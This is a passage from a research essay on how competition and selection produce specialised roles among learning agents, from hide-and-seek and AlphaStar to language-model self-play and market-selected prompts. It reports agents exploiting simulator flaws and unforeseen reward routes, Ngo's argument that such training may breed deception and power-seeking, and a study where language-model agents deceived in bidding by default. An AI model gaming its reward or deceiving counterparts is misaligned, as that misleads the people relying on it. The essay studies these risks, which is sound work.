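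Leibo and colleagues call the sequence of problems that learning agents create for each other an autocurriculum. A player may learn the best reply to its opponent's current strategy. If the opponent then changes strategy, that reply loses value, and the player's ordinary pursuit of reward leads it to try something else, without either player needing curiosity or a teacher. The player's new strategy then changes the opponent's problem.

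Training agents against each other doesn't guarantee progress. In rock–paper–scissors, if one player always chooses rock, its opponent learns to choose paper. The first player then learns to choose scissors, and the opponent switches to rock. Each new strategy beats the one before it, but neither player gets better overall. For this reason, successful self-play programs usually train against a large set of past versions as well as the latest one. Against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, every choice wins a third of the time and loses a third of the time, so a player gains nothing by switching.

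Leibo and colleagues apply the term "autocurriculum" to both species and learning agents. This is reasonable for describing arms races, but it means that an autocurriculum is not in itself evidence of selection.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with random walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. An agent can move, grab a nearby object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

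After the preparation phase, hiders get a reward of +1 while all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite. An agent that goes too far outside the arena also gets −10. The reward has no term for boxes, ramps or locks.

At first, seekers chased and hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million games, seekers learned to move a ramp up to a shelter and jump in. About 10 million games later, hiders learned to prevent this by dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building.

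Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage. But after about 380 million games in total, seekers began taking a box to one of the locked ramps, using the ramp to climb onto the box, and riding the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" works because an agent can apply a force to itself even when it isn't touching the ground, and if it has grabbed the box beneath it, the box moves too. Hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built a shelter. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted the chasing and the forts but not box surfing. OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

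The agents found other flaws. Some hiders left the arena, using boxes as shields, and some agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics simulation.

Most of these strategies were useful only because of what the other side had already learned. A seeker has little use for a ramp until hiders build shelters, and no reason to surf until hiders lock the ramps away. So the agents created some niches for each other, as Tierra's programs did. The designers still had a large influence. They supplied the ramps deliberately and made surfing possible by accident, through how they programmed movement. When the designers removed the walls, agents reached only four stages. With no walls and one agent per team, agents reached only two, and hiders carried boxes around as shields. Baker and colleagues say the game as it stands will probably not produce more than six stages, which fits the objection that artificial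 evolution stalls.

In another version of the game, the hiders had to protect 50 food pellets. Seekers gained 3 points for each pellet they collected, and hiders lost 3. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and trapped them there with boxes. While two hiders pushed, the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box for the trap without blocking the others' way out.

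This looks like division of labour, and the main game showed signs of it too. When defending against surfing, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. But these probably weren't stable roles. In the reported experiments, all the agents shared one network, so two hiders could behave differently only because of what each saw and remembered, or by chance. The stable difference was between hiders and seekers, and the rules of the game assigned it.

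Like Cleanup, hide-and-seek involved learning but not evolution, because no variant left more copies than another.

### AlphaStar's league

By contrast, people wrote the roles into the training scheme for DeepMind's AlphaStar. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a war game in which players can't see everything their opponents do. According to *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), ordinary self-play was not enough to produce strong agents for this game. One problem is that strategies can beat each other in cycles (*AI in Human-computer Gaming*, 2021).

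DeepMind first trained agents to imitate human games, then placed them in a league with three roles:

| Role | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and every player in the league | To become the final AlphaStar player |
| Main exploiter | Current and past main agents | To find weaknesses in the main agent |
| League exploiter | Every player in the league | To find weaknesses shared across the league |

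A main exploiter can specialise in a single trick that beats the main agent, even if it isn't good at StarCraft in general. The main agent then has to learn a defence. AlphaStar, which was trained this way, beat professional players and reached grandmaster rank in 2019.

DeepMind decided which kinds of player the league would contain, so the stable difference between main agents and exploiters was designed. It left open which weaknesses the exploiters would find. DeepMind had to add the exploiters, which is some evidence that competition alone doesn't reliably produce every useful role.

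Inheritance in the league was also limited. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the league keeps copies of past players as opponents, but each time it adds a copy of a main exploiter, it resets that exploiter to the model that imitated human games. The exploiter keeps nothing it learned before the reset. Main agents are never reset. Retraining exploiters this way takes a long time. When *TStarBot-X* (2020) rebuilt the league with the same number of training steps, a single exploiter period took more than ten days.

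### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind combined learning with selection in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). They trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Teams of two try to carry the opposing team's flag back to their own base, on a new random map each game.

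A reward for winning alone produced no learning, because one result after five minutes gives very little information about thousands of separate actions. So each agent had its own internal reward, a list of 13 weights for game events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The agent learned to maximise the total. Selection then acted on the agents, including their weights:

1. From time to time, the system compared an agent with another member of the population and estimated how likely a team of one was to beat a team of the other.
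2. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the losing agent copied the better agent's network, internal rewards and learning settings.
3. Small random changes followed. Most of the inherited rewards and settings had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%.
4. The new agent then learned for 1,000 games before any further changes of this kind.

This satisfies all three of Lewontin's principles. Offspring even inherited what their parents had learned, because they received the whole network. It is a breeder scenario, since DeepMind chose winning as the standard and its software controlled the copying.

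The agents' internal rewards changed over 450,000 games. Early on, agents put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag both doubled. The agents learned early to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Midway through training they often followed a teammate, but this mostly disappeared later, and towards the end they defended their home base more often.

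These curves don't show whether individual agents took on roles, and they don't separate the effects of selection from those of learning. Jaderberg and colleagues tested several simpler versions of the system, and agents trained by ordinary self-play with a hand-written reward levelled off below the skill of strong human players. But none of those versions was a neutral condition in which agents copied each other regardless of skill.

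A pair of agents from the full system captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Two professional game testers practised against a fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only 25% of games on random maps. But on one unchanging map, they won consistently after six hours by studying and avoiding the agents' preferred routes.

### Whether competition produces goals as well as skills

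Drawing on this line of work, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo warns in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* that multi-agent training is one of the likelier ways to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He points to humans, for whom competition provided challenges of about the right difficulty and the benefits of cooperation led to language and the accumulation of culture.

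He also argues that it is one of the more dangerous ways. Humans can be deceptive, manipulative and hungry for power, and competition with other humans plausibly led to many of these traits. An AI that learned only to answer questions might be safer and less goal-directed.

Ngo also suggests that agents that train together may learn many things that have more to do with competing or cooperating than with the task itself. This could be a problem for most approaches to safety, which rely on choosing a reward that is safe to pursue. He compares GPT-3, whose developers trained it directly to produce language, with humans, who developed language because it helped them even though evolution selected only for genetic fitness. So knowing what an agent is rewarded for may not be enough to predict what it will learn. Ngo adds that later training on real-world tasks may not override dangerous motivations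 acquired earlier. He presents these ideas as worth investigating and doesn't believe that all eight claims are true as stated.

Hide-and-seek supports the part of this argument about skills. The reward depended on who could see whom, and its designers did not foresee box surfing. The experiment provides much less support for the claim about goals. A sceptic can reply that the agents only found unexpected ways to maximise the reward the designers gave them. Seekers surfed because it helped them see hiders, and hiders trapped seekers in a corner because it protected the food.

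Nothing in the experiment refutes that view. A test like the one for Cleanup's cleaners would put trained hiders in an arena without seekers and check whether they still built shelters. Baker and colleagues did give their agents five new tasks, but retrained them on each with a new objective, so the results concern only the agents' skills.

Those results also support the sceptic's further point that such agents can do little outside their game. Agents with hide-and-seek training did only slightly better than two comparison groups on three of the five tasks. On another task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents with no previous training and ended up no better, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse.

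Capture the Flag comes closer to Ngo's comparison with human evolution. Agents were selected for winning, but each learned to maximise its own internal reward, whose weights had changed through mutation and copying. An agent could therefore learn to prevent captures even when captures didn't affect who won. There was a gap between the designers' standard and what the agents pursued, but it was narrow because people had chosen the 13 rewarded events and could read the weights directly.

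Competition also may not favour bad traits in particular. In the comments on Ngo's post, one reader pointed out that honesty arose among humans in the same way as deception. Another replied that honesty evolved because it benefited groups, and that this pressure may be missing when an AI deals with people. Both points seem right, so the result probably depends on who the agents deal with and how often they meet again.

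### Self-play with language models

Language models are a better test of whether skills learned in a game carry over to other tasks, since a model that has learned to play poker can still answer a mathematics question. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three text games: noughts and crosses, a very small version of poker, and a negotiation over resources. The same model played both sides, and the only reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

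One side's win is the other's loss, so the two rewards in every game add up to zero. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward for that seat in that game from each result. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and a loss as −1 − 0.4 = −1.4. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning before each move gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their scores on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

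With the correction, scores rose on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning, although the training included no problems from them. The table compares average scores after self-play with those after imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
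| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The last two models, which had already received further training (in one case on reasoning), gained much less. So self-play may partly bring out abilities that other training would bring out too.

Liu and colleagues attribute the self-play model's reasoning gains to the autocurriculum. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than the self-play model's. The self-play model kept winning about half its games against a slightly earlier version of itself. This could happen if both versions were improving together or if neither was improving, so the scores on the outside tests are stronger evidence of improvement.

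To find out which reasoning habits carried over from games to mathematics, Liu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the trained model worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, perhaps because fewer mathematics problems call for it. Training rewarded neither habit directly, but both are common in ordinary mathematical writing, so the games may have made existing habits more frequent without creating new ones.

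Later work is less encouraging. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stratagem* that rewarding only wins and losses also reinforces rules of thumb that are useless outside the game, such as "King beats Queen". They reran SPIRAL with its official code on Qwen3-4B-Base, and the model scored 45% on AMC-23, a mathematics competition test, down from 50% before training. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same test. AMC-23 is short, so the five-point drop may reflect only a few answers, but the two studies' results are far apart.

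Feng and colleagues' own method, which reached 60%, uses GPT-4 to grade the reasoning in a sample of the games. It gives more weight to games with abstract reasoning and rewards reasoning that develops from turn to turn. This seems to help, but it also means the designers specify the kind of thinking they want instead of leaving it to competition.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, separated the effects of imitation and self-play on a larger scale. They had language models write 26 new games and expanded these, along with SPIRAL's three, into 336 variants. Qwen3-4B-Base first imitated a larger model's play, which raised its average on 13 tests from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised it to 64.9. Across four models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. These gains are much smaller than SPIRAL's, but the studies used different sets of tests, and *GameSmith*'s models had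 already learned from a stronger player before self-play began.

The variety of games mattered more than the amount of training data. With the amount of data fixed, models that imitated play from 23 families of games scored an average of 63.5, compared with 59.1 for four families. Self-play added the most on logic problems, which Li and colleagues describe as the tests most like the decisions in the games. Unplanned strategies therefore seem to carry over to other tasks, but mostly to similar ones, and they add only a few points when the model has already learned from a better player.

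These results all concern skills. *Evolving Deception* (2026) examined one of the traits that worry Ngo. It measured how often language-model agents deceived others when bidding against each other, before the agents had evolved. They deceived by default, at rates above 84%, and explicit permission led them to use more deception without winning more often. Competition within the experiment cannot explain those rates, because the agents had not yet adapted to it. To show that competitive training increases deception, researchers would therefore need to show that the rate had risen from its initial level, not just that it was high afterward.

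SPIRAL and *GameSmith* can't show whether lasting roles would develop among language models either, because one model plays both seats and is told which seat it has. Developers of commercial systems have often assigned roles too. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Claude Research, where Anthropic's prompts set up separate agents for searching and for citations. Epoch AI expected training to replace such instructions, with models learning how many helpers to start and how to divide the work. Developers would then reward the result without specifying who does what, as Mao and Perrault did in Cleanup.

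## Agents that divide up resources

The players in SPIRAL compete only to beat each other. Agents that depend on a limited resource compete with every other agent that uses it in the same way, so an agent can sometimes gain more by doing something different than by doing the same thing better. Ecologists have studied this kind of competition since the early twentieth century, and their theory gives some idea of when it should split a population into specialists.

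### Competitive exclusion and the advantage of being rare

According to the competitive exclusion principle, two types that live in exactly the same way cannot both persist. The biologist Georgy Gause found support for it in the 1930s in experiments on protozoa that used similar resources. Hardin (1960) stated it in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* as "complete competitors cannot coexist".

Under the replicator equation, if two types use the same resource in the same way but one leaves 1% more copies per generation, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. Starting from equal numbers, the type that leaves more copies outnumbers the other by about 2.7 to 1 after 100 generations and by about 21,000 to 1 after 1,000. Crowding doesn't slow this down, because it hurts both types equally. If the two types leave equal numbers of copies on average, drift eventually removes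 one of them.

For both types to last, each must be fitter when it is rarer, as *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution* explains. Sharing a reward can have this effect, as in the two fields. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* describes the usual test, which is to add a few members of one type to a settled community and see whether their numbers rise. Chow and colleagues ran this test in Avida.

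A shared reward produces specialists only if there is also a trade-off, in which getting better at using one resource makes an agent worse at using another. Agents that could use every resource equally well would go wherever was least crowded. *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* gives such trade-offs as the reason one genotype cannot exclude all the others.

Learning also changes the theory's predictions. Competition eliminates a type that reproduces too slowly, but a learning agent that does badly remains in the next round and can change its behaviour.

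### Separate regions in Neural MMO

*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) models its environment on online role-playing games, in which many players share one persistent world. New agents appear at the edge of a map with 32 units of food, 32 of water and 10 of health. Each time step uses up one unit of food and one of water. An agent that runs out of food or water loses one point of health per step, or two if it runs out of both, and dies when its health reaches zero.

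Stepping onto a forest tile gives an agent 5 units of food. The tile is then bare and has a 2.5% chance of regrowing at each step, so it takes 40 steps on average to recover. Water never runs out. Agents can also attack each other, which transfers food and water from the victim to the attacker. An agent's only reward is one point for each step it stays alive.

The agents belonged to one, two, four or eight populations, and the members of each population shared a neural network. On a fixed map, a single population tended to follow one long route into the interior. Eight populations followed many shorter routes and kept largely to different regions. Suarez and colleagues explain that agents can't outcompete members of their own population, because they share the same network, so each population tends to look for an area with enough food for all its members.

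The evidence for this separation is a set of maps that show each population's visits in a different colour. Suarez and colleagues compared the maps by eye and gave no numerical measure of overlap. The maps can't show that competition caused the separation, because networks that start from different random weights might settle on different routes even if they never met. Training the eight populations in separate worlds and then overlaying their routes would have tested this. The maps were noisier when agents had some incentive to fight.

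Neural MMO has births and deaths but hardly any selection. The program picks each new agent's network at random, with an equal chance for every population. A population whose agents live longer therefore gets no more births than the others, and its network changes only through learning.

### Populations that grow where they succeed

DeepMind had already linked population size to success. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, named their method after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations grow when incomes rise. In their system, agents of the same species share a network and spread out over many copies of one environment, called islands. After each episode, a species shifts its members towards the islands where they earned most. A weight for each island determines the island's share of the species. Apart from a term that keeps a few individuals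 everywhere, the weight changes by

*α* × share × (return on this island − mean return),

where *α* is a small step size. This is the expression that appears in the replicator equation, here applied to where agents live. The total number of agents stays at 960, and each species has a fixed, equal part of it. So a species can crowd onto the islands that suit it, but it can neither die out nor take over. Leibo and colleagues accordingly describe the method as a model of migration.

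In one game, Clamity, agents start as larvae in the middle of a map and can settle once, after which they stay settled for the rest of the episode. A settled clam grows a shell and earns reward by filtering food, but clams whose shells touch earn nothing. The richer feeding spots are more than ten steps away. An agent that trained alone learned to settle immediately, because it lost some reward with each step of delay. Even adding a reward for curiosity didn't reliably get it to the richer spots. Agents that trained in crowds swam outwards to avoid each other, found the richer spots, and still went to them when tested alone. Fixed crowds of 32 also found them, though apparently less consistently than crowds that grew and shrank.

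Crowding in Clamity led agents to a new behaviour, but they could all learn the same one. A second game, Allelopathy, was used to study specialisation. Its agents eat two kinds of shrub, and each kind suppresses the other's growth nearby. The reward for eating a shrub rises with every shrub of the same kind eaten in a row, up to 250, and drops to 1 when the agent switches, so agents earn more per shrub by sticking to one kind. Each specialist also helps those that eat the other kind, by removing shrubs that would suppress their food.

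Four species of 240 agents each earned more reward than one species of 960, both in total and per agent. A single species has to use one network to eat both kinds of shrub and to choose between them. With several species, one that happens to favour one kind of shrub gets better at eating it, and its neighbours then gain by favouring the other kind. The same was true when one kind of shrub was more common but gave a reward of at most 8, although the species that specialised in that kind were clearly worse off.

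The designers put both niches into the game and set the penalty for switching, but they did not specify which species would eat which shrub or how many of each species would live on an island.

### Winner-take-all learning without a diversity bonus

A more recent study makes a stronger claim, that competition alone is enough to turn identical learners into specialists. Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, had eight learners make forecasts from real data in six domains: cryptocurrency prices, commodity prices, weather, sunlight, New York taxi traffic and air quality. Li divided each domain into four kinds of conditions (six for traffic) and supplied five forecasting methods. The weather, for example, could be clear, cloudy, rainy or extreme. Each of the 500 rounds has four steps:

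1. The program draws one of the conditions.
2. Each learner picks a method, favouring those that have worked for it under these conditions.
3. The learner with the highest reward wins. An optional bonus raises a learner's reward when the conditions match its speciality.
4. Only the winner learns. It becomes more confident in the method it used, and its "affinity" for the current conditions rises.

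A win raises the winner's affinity from *a* to *a* + 0.1(1 − *a*), and the program then rescales all the winner's affinities to add up to 1. With four conditions, each affinity starts at 0.25. A first win raises one of them to 0.325, and rescaling then lowers it to about 0.30 and the others to about 0.23.

Li measured specialisation with an entropy-based index, 1 − *H*/log *R*, where *R* is the number of conditions and *H* is the sum of −*a* log *a* over a learner's affinities *a*. The index is 0 when the affinities are all equal and 1 when one condition has all the affinity. The last column of the table shows the affinity for a learner's favourite condition that would give each average score if there were four conditions and the other three had equal affinities.

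| Set-up | Average index | Affinity for favourite condition |
|---|---|---|
| Learners choose methods at random | 0.127 | about 53% |
| Competition, no bonus | 0.329 | about 71% |
| Competition, bonus of 0.3 | 0.747 | about 92% |

Without the bonus, the index ranged from 0.256 for sunlight to 0.501 for air quality, above the random level in every domain. Li reports effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) between 15.9 and 32.1, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. But these compare runs with the bonus to populations in which every learner used the single best method and the index was almost exactly zero. They therefore don't measure how much specialisation competition produces by itself.

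Li attributes the result to competitive exclusion, in which learners crowded into one niche gain by moving to a less contested one. This doesn't fit the algorithm very well, because every learner competes under every condition and so has no less contested niche to move to. When the bonus is zero, affinity only records past wins and has no effect on who wins. A more likely explanation is that early wins lead to later ones. A learner that wins in rainy weather becomes more confident in a good method for rain and so wins more often when it rains, while the losers learn nothing. No rule assigned rain to that learner, so this may still be an unspecified role, but it would arise from those early wins without any advantage to being rare.

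The setting also limits how far the result extends, because Li defined the conditions by hand and chose methods that suited different conditions. Li expects softer competition, with several winners per round, to weaken the specialisation. Populations with specialists forecast 26.5% better on average than populations restricted to the single best method, but Li didn't compare them with a single forecaster that switches methods as conditions change. Such a forecaster might do just as well.

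### Factions around a limited resource

Li's learners were simple statistical programs. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) used seven small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, to represent devices that compete for something like charging slots. In each round, an agent either requests the resource or holds back. If the number of requests is within capacity, agents that requested the resource gain a point and those that held back lose one. If requests exceed capacity, the system is overloaded and the scores are reversed.

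Each model reads the recent numbers of requests and predicts the next one. The program turns this into a probability *q* that demand will stay within capacity. Every agent also has a disposition *p* between 0 and 1, and makes a request with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

When *q* is 0.8, an agent with *p* = 1 follows the forecast and makes a request 80% of the time, while an agent with *p* = 0 does the opposite and makes one 20% of the time. The seven dispositions started evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and could then change with experience.

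In the most elaborate version, agents also belonged to factions. An agent's loyalty to its faction rose or fell depending on how they performed, and if it fell too low, the agent moved to the faction closest to its own disposition. Within about 50 rounds, the agents typically sorted themselves into three that followed the forecast, three that opposed it and one on its own. This split was fairly stable over the 500 rounds.

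The effect on the whole system depended on scarcity. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, agents that flipped suitably weighted coins overloaded the system least. Above that level, diverse models that learned from experience did better. Factions reduced overload when the resource was scarce, because they limited how many agents could act together. If all members of a faction do the same thing, its contribution to the variance of demand grows with the square of its size, so factions of three, three and one contribute 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, compared with 49 for a single faction of seven. In a test with 15 agents, factions lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population, but raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%.

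Johnson also reports that some individuals profited from the collective failure. With room for only one agent, forecast-followers in factions won 84.2% of rounds, while the system was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. But agents win an overloaded round only by holding back. Even if the followers won all of the 8.5% of rounds without overload, at least 75.7 of their 84.2 percentage points came from rounds in which they didn't request the resource. Most of their wins therefore came from correctly predicting overload, not from getting a charging slot.

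This is weak evidence of factions that nobody designed, because Johnson programmed the rule for joining and leaving them. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups on their own. The agents' starting dispositions largely determined which of them grouped together. For instance, one OPT model sided with the two Pythia models and not with the other OPT model.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with larger commercial models in groups of three or four. When four agents shared a resource with room for two, the larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin flip would overload it in 31.25%. They acknowledge that model size was not the only difference between the runs.

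Mori and Johnson also describe three "tribes" of agents, called Aggressive, Conservative and Opportunistic. They pooled 154 agents from 43 runs and set a clustering program to sort them into three clusters. The tribes are therefore statistical categories rather than factions within a group, and most of the agents never met. Most had also received personality prompts, and 58% of those told to be cautious were classed as Conservative, so the prompts account for at least some of the differences.

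### When rarity pays but nobody moves

Without a grouping rule, newer models often fail to divide up a resource at all. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose repeatedly between two identical roads. Each trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the fraction of drivers on the chosen road. Each day, the agents received a message naming the road that had been less crowded the day before and warning that many drivers were expected to switch to it.

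About 96% of the agents then stayed on the crowded road. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, each of the 47 takes 95.2 minutes, and any one of them could cut this to 26.4 minutes by switching alone. Hardly any switched, and the crowding lasted for 100 rounds in all ten runs. Without the warning, the same models kept close to an even split. Models from two other companies also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but did not stay crowded on one road.

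Groups made up entirely of people stayed near balance. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. Taking the road that others avoided was a rewarding niche, but in the all-agent groups nearly every agent reacted to the warning in the same way.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) looked for ways to make agents differ. Nine agents, each with one job, chose between server A, which could complete six jobs, and server B, which could complete two. All nine had just learned that A was working again. Four of the five models sent nearly every request to A, so the agents completed about six jobs and left B idle. An agent had a 6 in 9 chance of success at A but would have been certain to succeed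 at B. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B and completed 4.88 jobs on average.

Since the agents had identical prompts and couldn't see each other's choices, the best they could do was to all pick A with the same probability. At the ideal probability, about 74%, they would complete 7.40 jobs on average, but no model reached that. The researchers then put a random number in each prompt without saying what it was for. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs when each agent got a different number and 5.12 when the whole group got the same one. Gemini completed 7.25 and 5.50, while Claude Haiku 5.5 kept sending everything to A. Choosing the less common option was an advantage in every version, but agents could only benefit if something made them different from each other, much as selection needs variation to act on.

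Communication may also make agents differ. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) lists specialisation among the behaviours that emerged in a team of four. The agents had instructions to make reusable tools, share notes and report honestly, but the only instruction about roles was to decide for themselves how to share the work. They had a common goal and a shared memory, so they divided the work by cooperating, without competing for a resource.

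### Whether a role stays with the agent

A role may belong to an agent, which keeps it wherever it goes, or to a place, where any agent would take it up. Moving agents around can help show which. Parker, O'Connor and Asaro (2026), in *Niching Agents in The Core*, did this with evolving pilots in a space-combat game. They confined four populations of 30 agents to different quarters of a map for 72 hours. When an agent that had survived for at least three seconds shot down another, the victim returned with a mixture of both agents' genes, so the agents evolved without any score.

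Parker and colleagues then matched 16 agents from each quarter against 16 visitors from another. Agents from the two less cluttered quarters won both at home and away, probably because they had spent less effort on avoiding walls and had become better at fighting. Since the home side didn't always win, even deliberately keeping the populations apart hadn't made all of them specialists in their own terrain.

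The other experiments didn't include a transfer test like this, but their designs suggest what would happen if a new agent replaced an old one.

| Study | Niches present from the start | What carries the role | What a replacement would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suarez and colleagues | Regions of a fixed map | The population's network | Keep to its population's region |
| Leibo and colleagues | Two kinds of shrub | The species' network | Eat its species' usual shrub |
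| Li | Conditions and methods suited to them | Each learner's confidence in its methods | Start without a speciality |
| Johnson | Following or opposing a forecast | The agent's disposition | Depend on the disposition it was given |
| Ezaki and colleagues (servers) | Two servers | A number in the prompt, for some models | Act like any agent with that number |

Only the first two systems regularly replaced individuals during training. Their roles could outlast the agents that held them because each newcomer received an already trained network, so a role belonged more to the population than to any one agent. In Li's system, a replacement would have to win before it could learn, and an experienced learner might take over the vacant speciality first.

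The server experiment is the clearest case of a role that isn't tied to a particular agent. In one test, Sol chose server B in none of the 150 decisions where it drew a number below 0.7, and in 44 of the 66 where the number was higher. The same agent would probably have switched servers if it had drawn a different number. Each agent made only one such choice, so the experiment can't show whether the division would have lasted.

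## Language-model agents selected by a market

In the server experiment, the differences between prompts lasted for only one choice. If operators copy the prompts of agents that do well and drop the rest, these differences can build up, so a population of agents can evolve while the underlying model stays the same. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a deliberately simple market to study what this selection produces.

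### Twenty agents and two payment rules

All twenty agents in the market run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, and differ only in their system prompts. The researchers wrote a two-sentence prompt about working for an arithmetic-answering service and had Claude rewrite it to produce the twenty starting prompts. In each of 25 rounds, the agents receive one arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and submit an answer.

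Each round has four steps:

1. Every agent submits an answer and earns 100 units of currency, whether the answer is right or wrong.
2. The program applies the market's payment rule. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500 units and length costs nothing. In the other, errors cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) costs 1 unit.
3. Any agent whose balance is below zero goes bankrupt and leaves.
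4. To replace it, the program picks one of the five most profitable survivors at random. Claude rewrites that agent's prompt with some variation, and the new agent starts with 1,000 units.

The agents aren't told the payment rule, that they can go bankrupt, or whether their answers are right, and they have no memory of earlier rounds. Claude's instruction for rewriting a prompt doesn't mention the market either.

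An average agent in the first round is right 37% of the time and uses about 310 tokens. In the market that fines errors, it gains 100 units for a right answer and loses 400 for a wrong one. Three wrong answers in a row would take it from 1,000 units to 600, 200 and then −200. On average it loses 0.63 × 400 − 0.37 × 100 = 215 units a round, and it would have to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the market that charges for tokens, the same agent loses 310 − 100 = 210 units a round however good its answers are, and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. It would have to cut its use to 100 tokens a round to break even in that market.

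Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, as well as ten runs of a neutral condition with no payments. The table gives averages for the first and last rounds and shows how many of the twenty original agents still had descendants at the end.

| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Founders with descendants | Share of largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
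| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Each market produced more of what it rewarded, but accuracy also collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though no rule there penalised right answers. The prompts show how this happened. Fines led to prompts such as "You are a rigorous mathematics assistant", with instructions to work step by step and double-check. Token charges led to prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

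An agent suited to one market would fail in the other. An agent with 94% accuracy that uses 443 tokens earns about 70 units a round in the market that charges for errors, but would go bankrupt in three rounds in the market that charges for tokens. Agents in the token market also hadn't finished adapting. The average agent used 160 tokens and was still losing 60 units a round, and about two agents went bankrupt per round over a run.

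### What the neutral condition shows

Mutations in Tierra were random errors, but here a language model writes them, and it may consistently push prompts in one direction. To measure this effect, the program runs a neutral condition in which it removes two agents at random each round and replaces them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents.

In the neutral condition, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% and token use also increased. With only ten runs, neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But Claude may well tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, and more elaborate prompts seem to produce longer and better answers.

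In the market where errors cost money, accuracy rose by 57 percentage points but ended only 27 points above the neutral condition. Selection may account for somewhat more than those 27 points, because the neutral condition replaced agents more than twice as often, which gave any bias in the rewriting more chances to act. The rise in token use is harder to attribute to selection, since the difference between 443 and 383 tokens was not significant. In the token market, selection worked against the apparent bias. Accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral condition, a gap about twice as large as its fall from its starting level.

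The number of surviving lineages should also be compared with the result without selection, where chance alone reduced twenty lineages to an average of 6.7. The token market replaced agents at almost the same rate, but in eight of its ten runs the whole final population descended from one founder. Part of this concentration comes from letting only five agents at a time become parents, which would remove some lineages even if prompts had no effect on profit. The market with fines kept more lineages, probably because it had fewer than one bankruptcy per round.

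### Correlated traits

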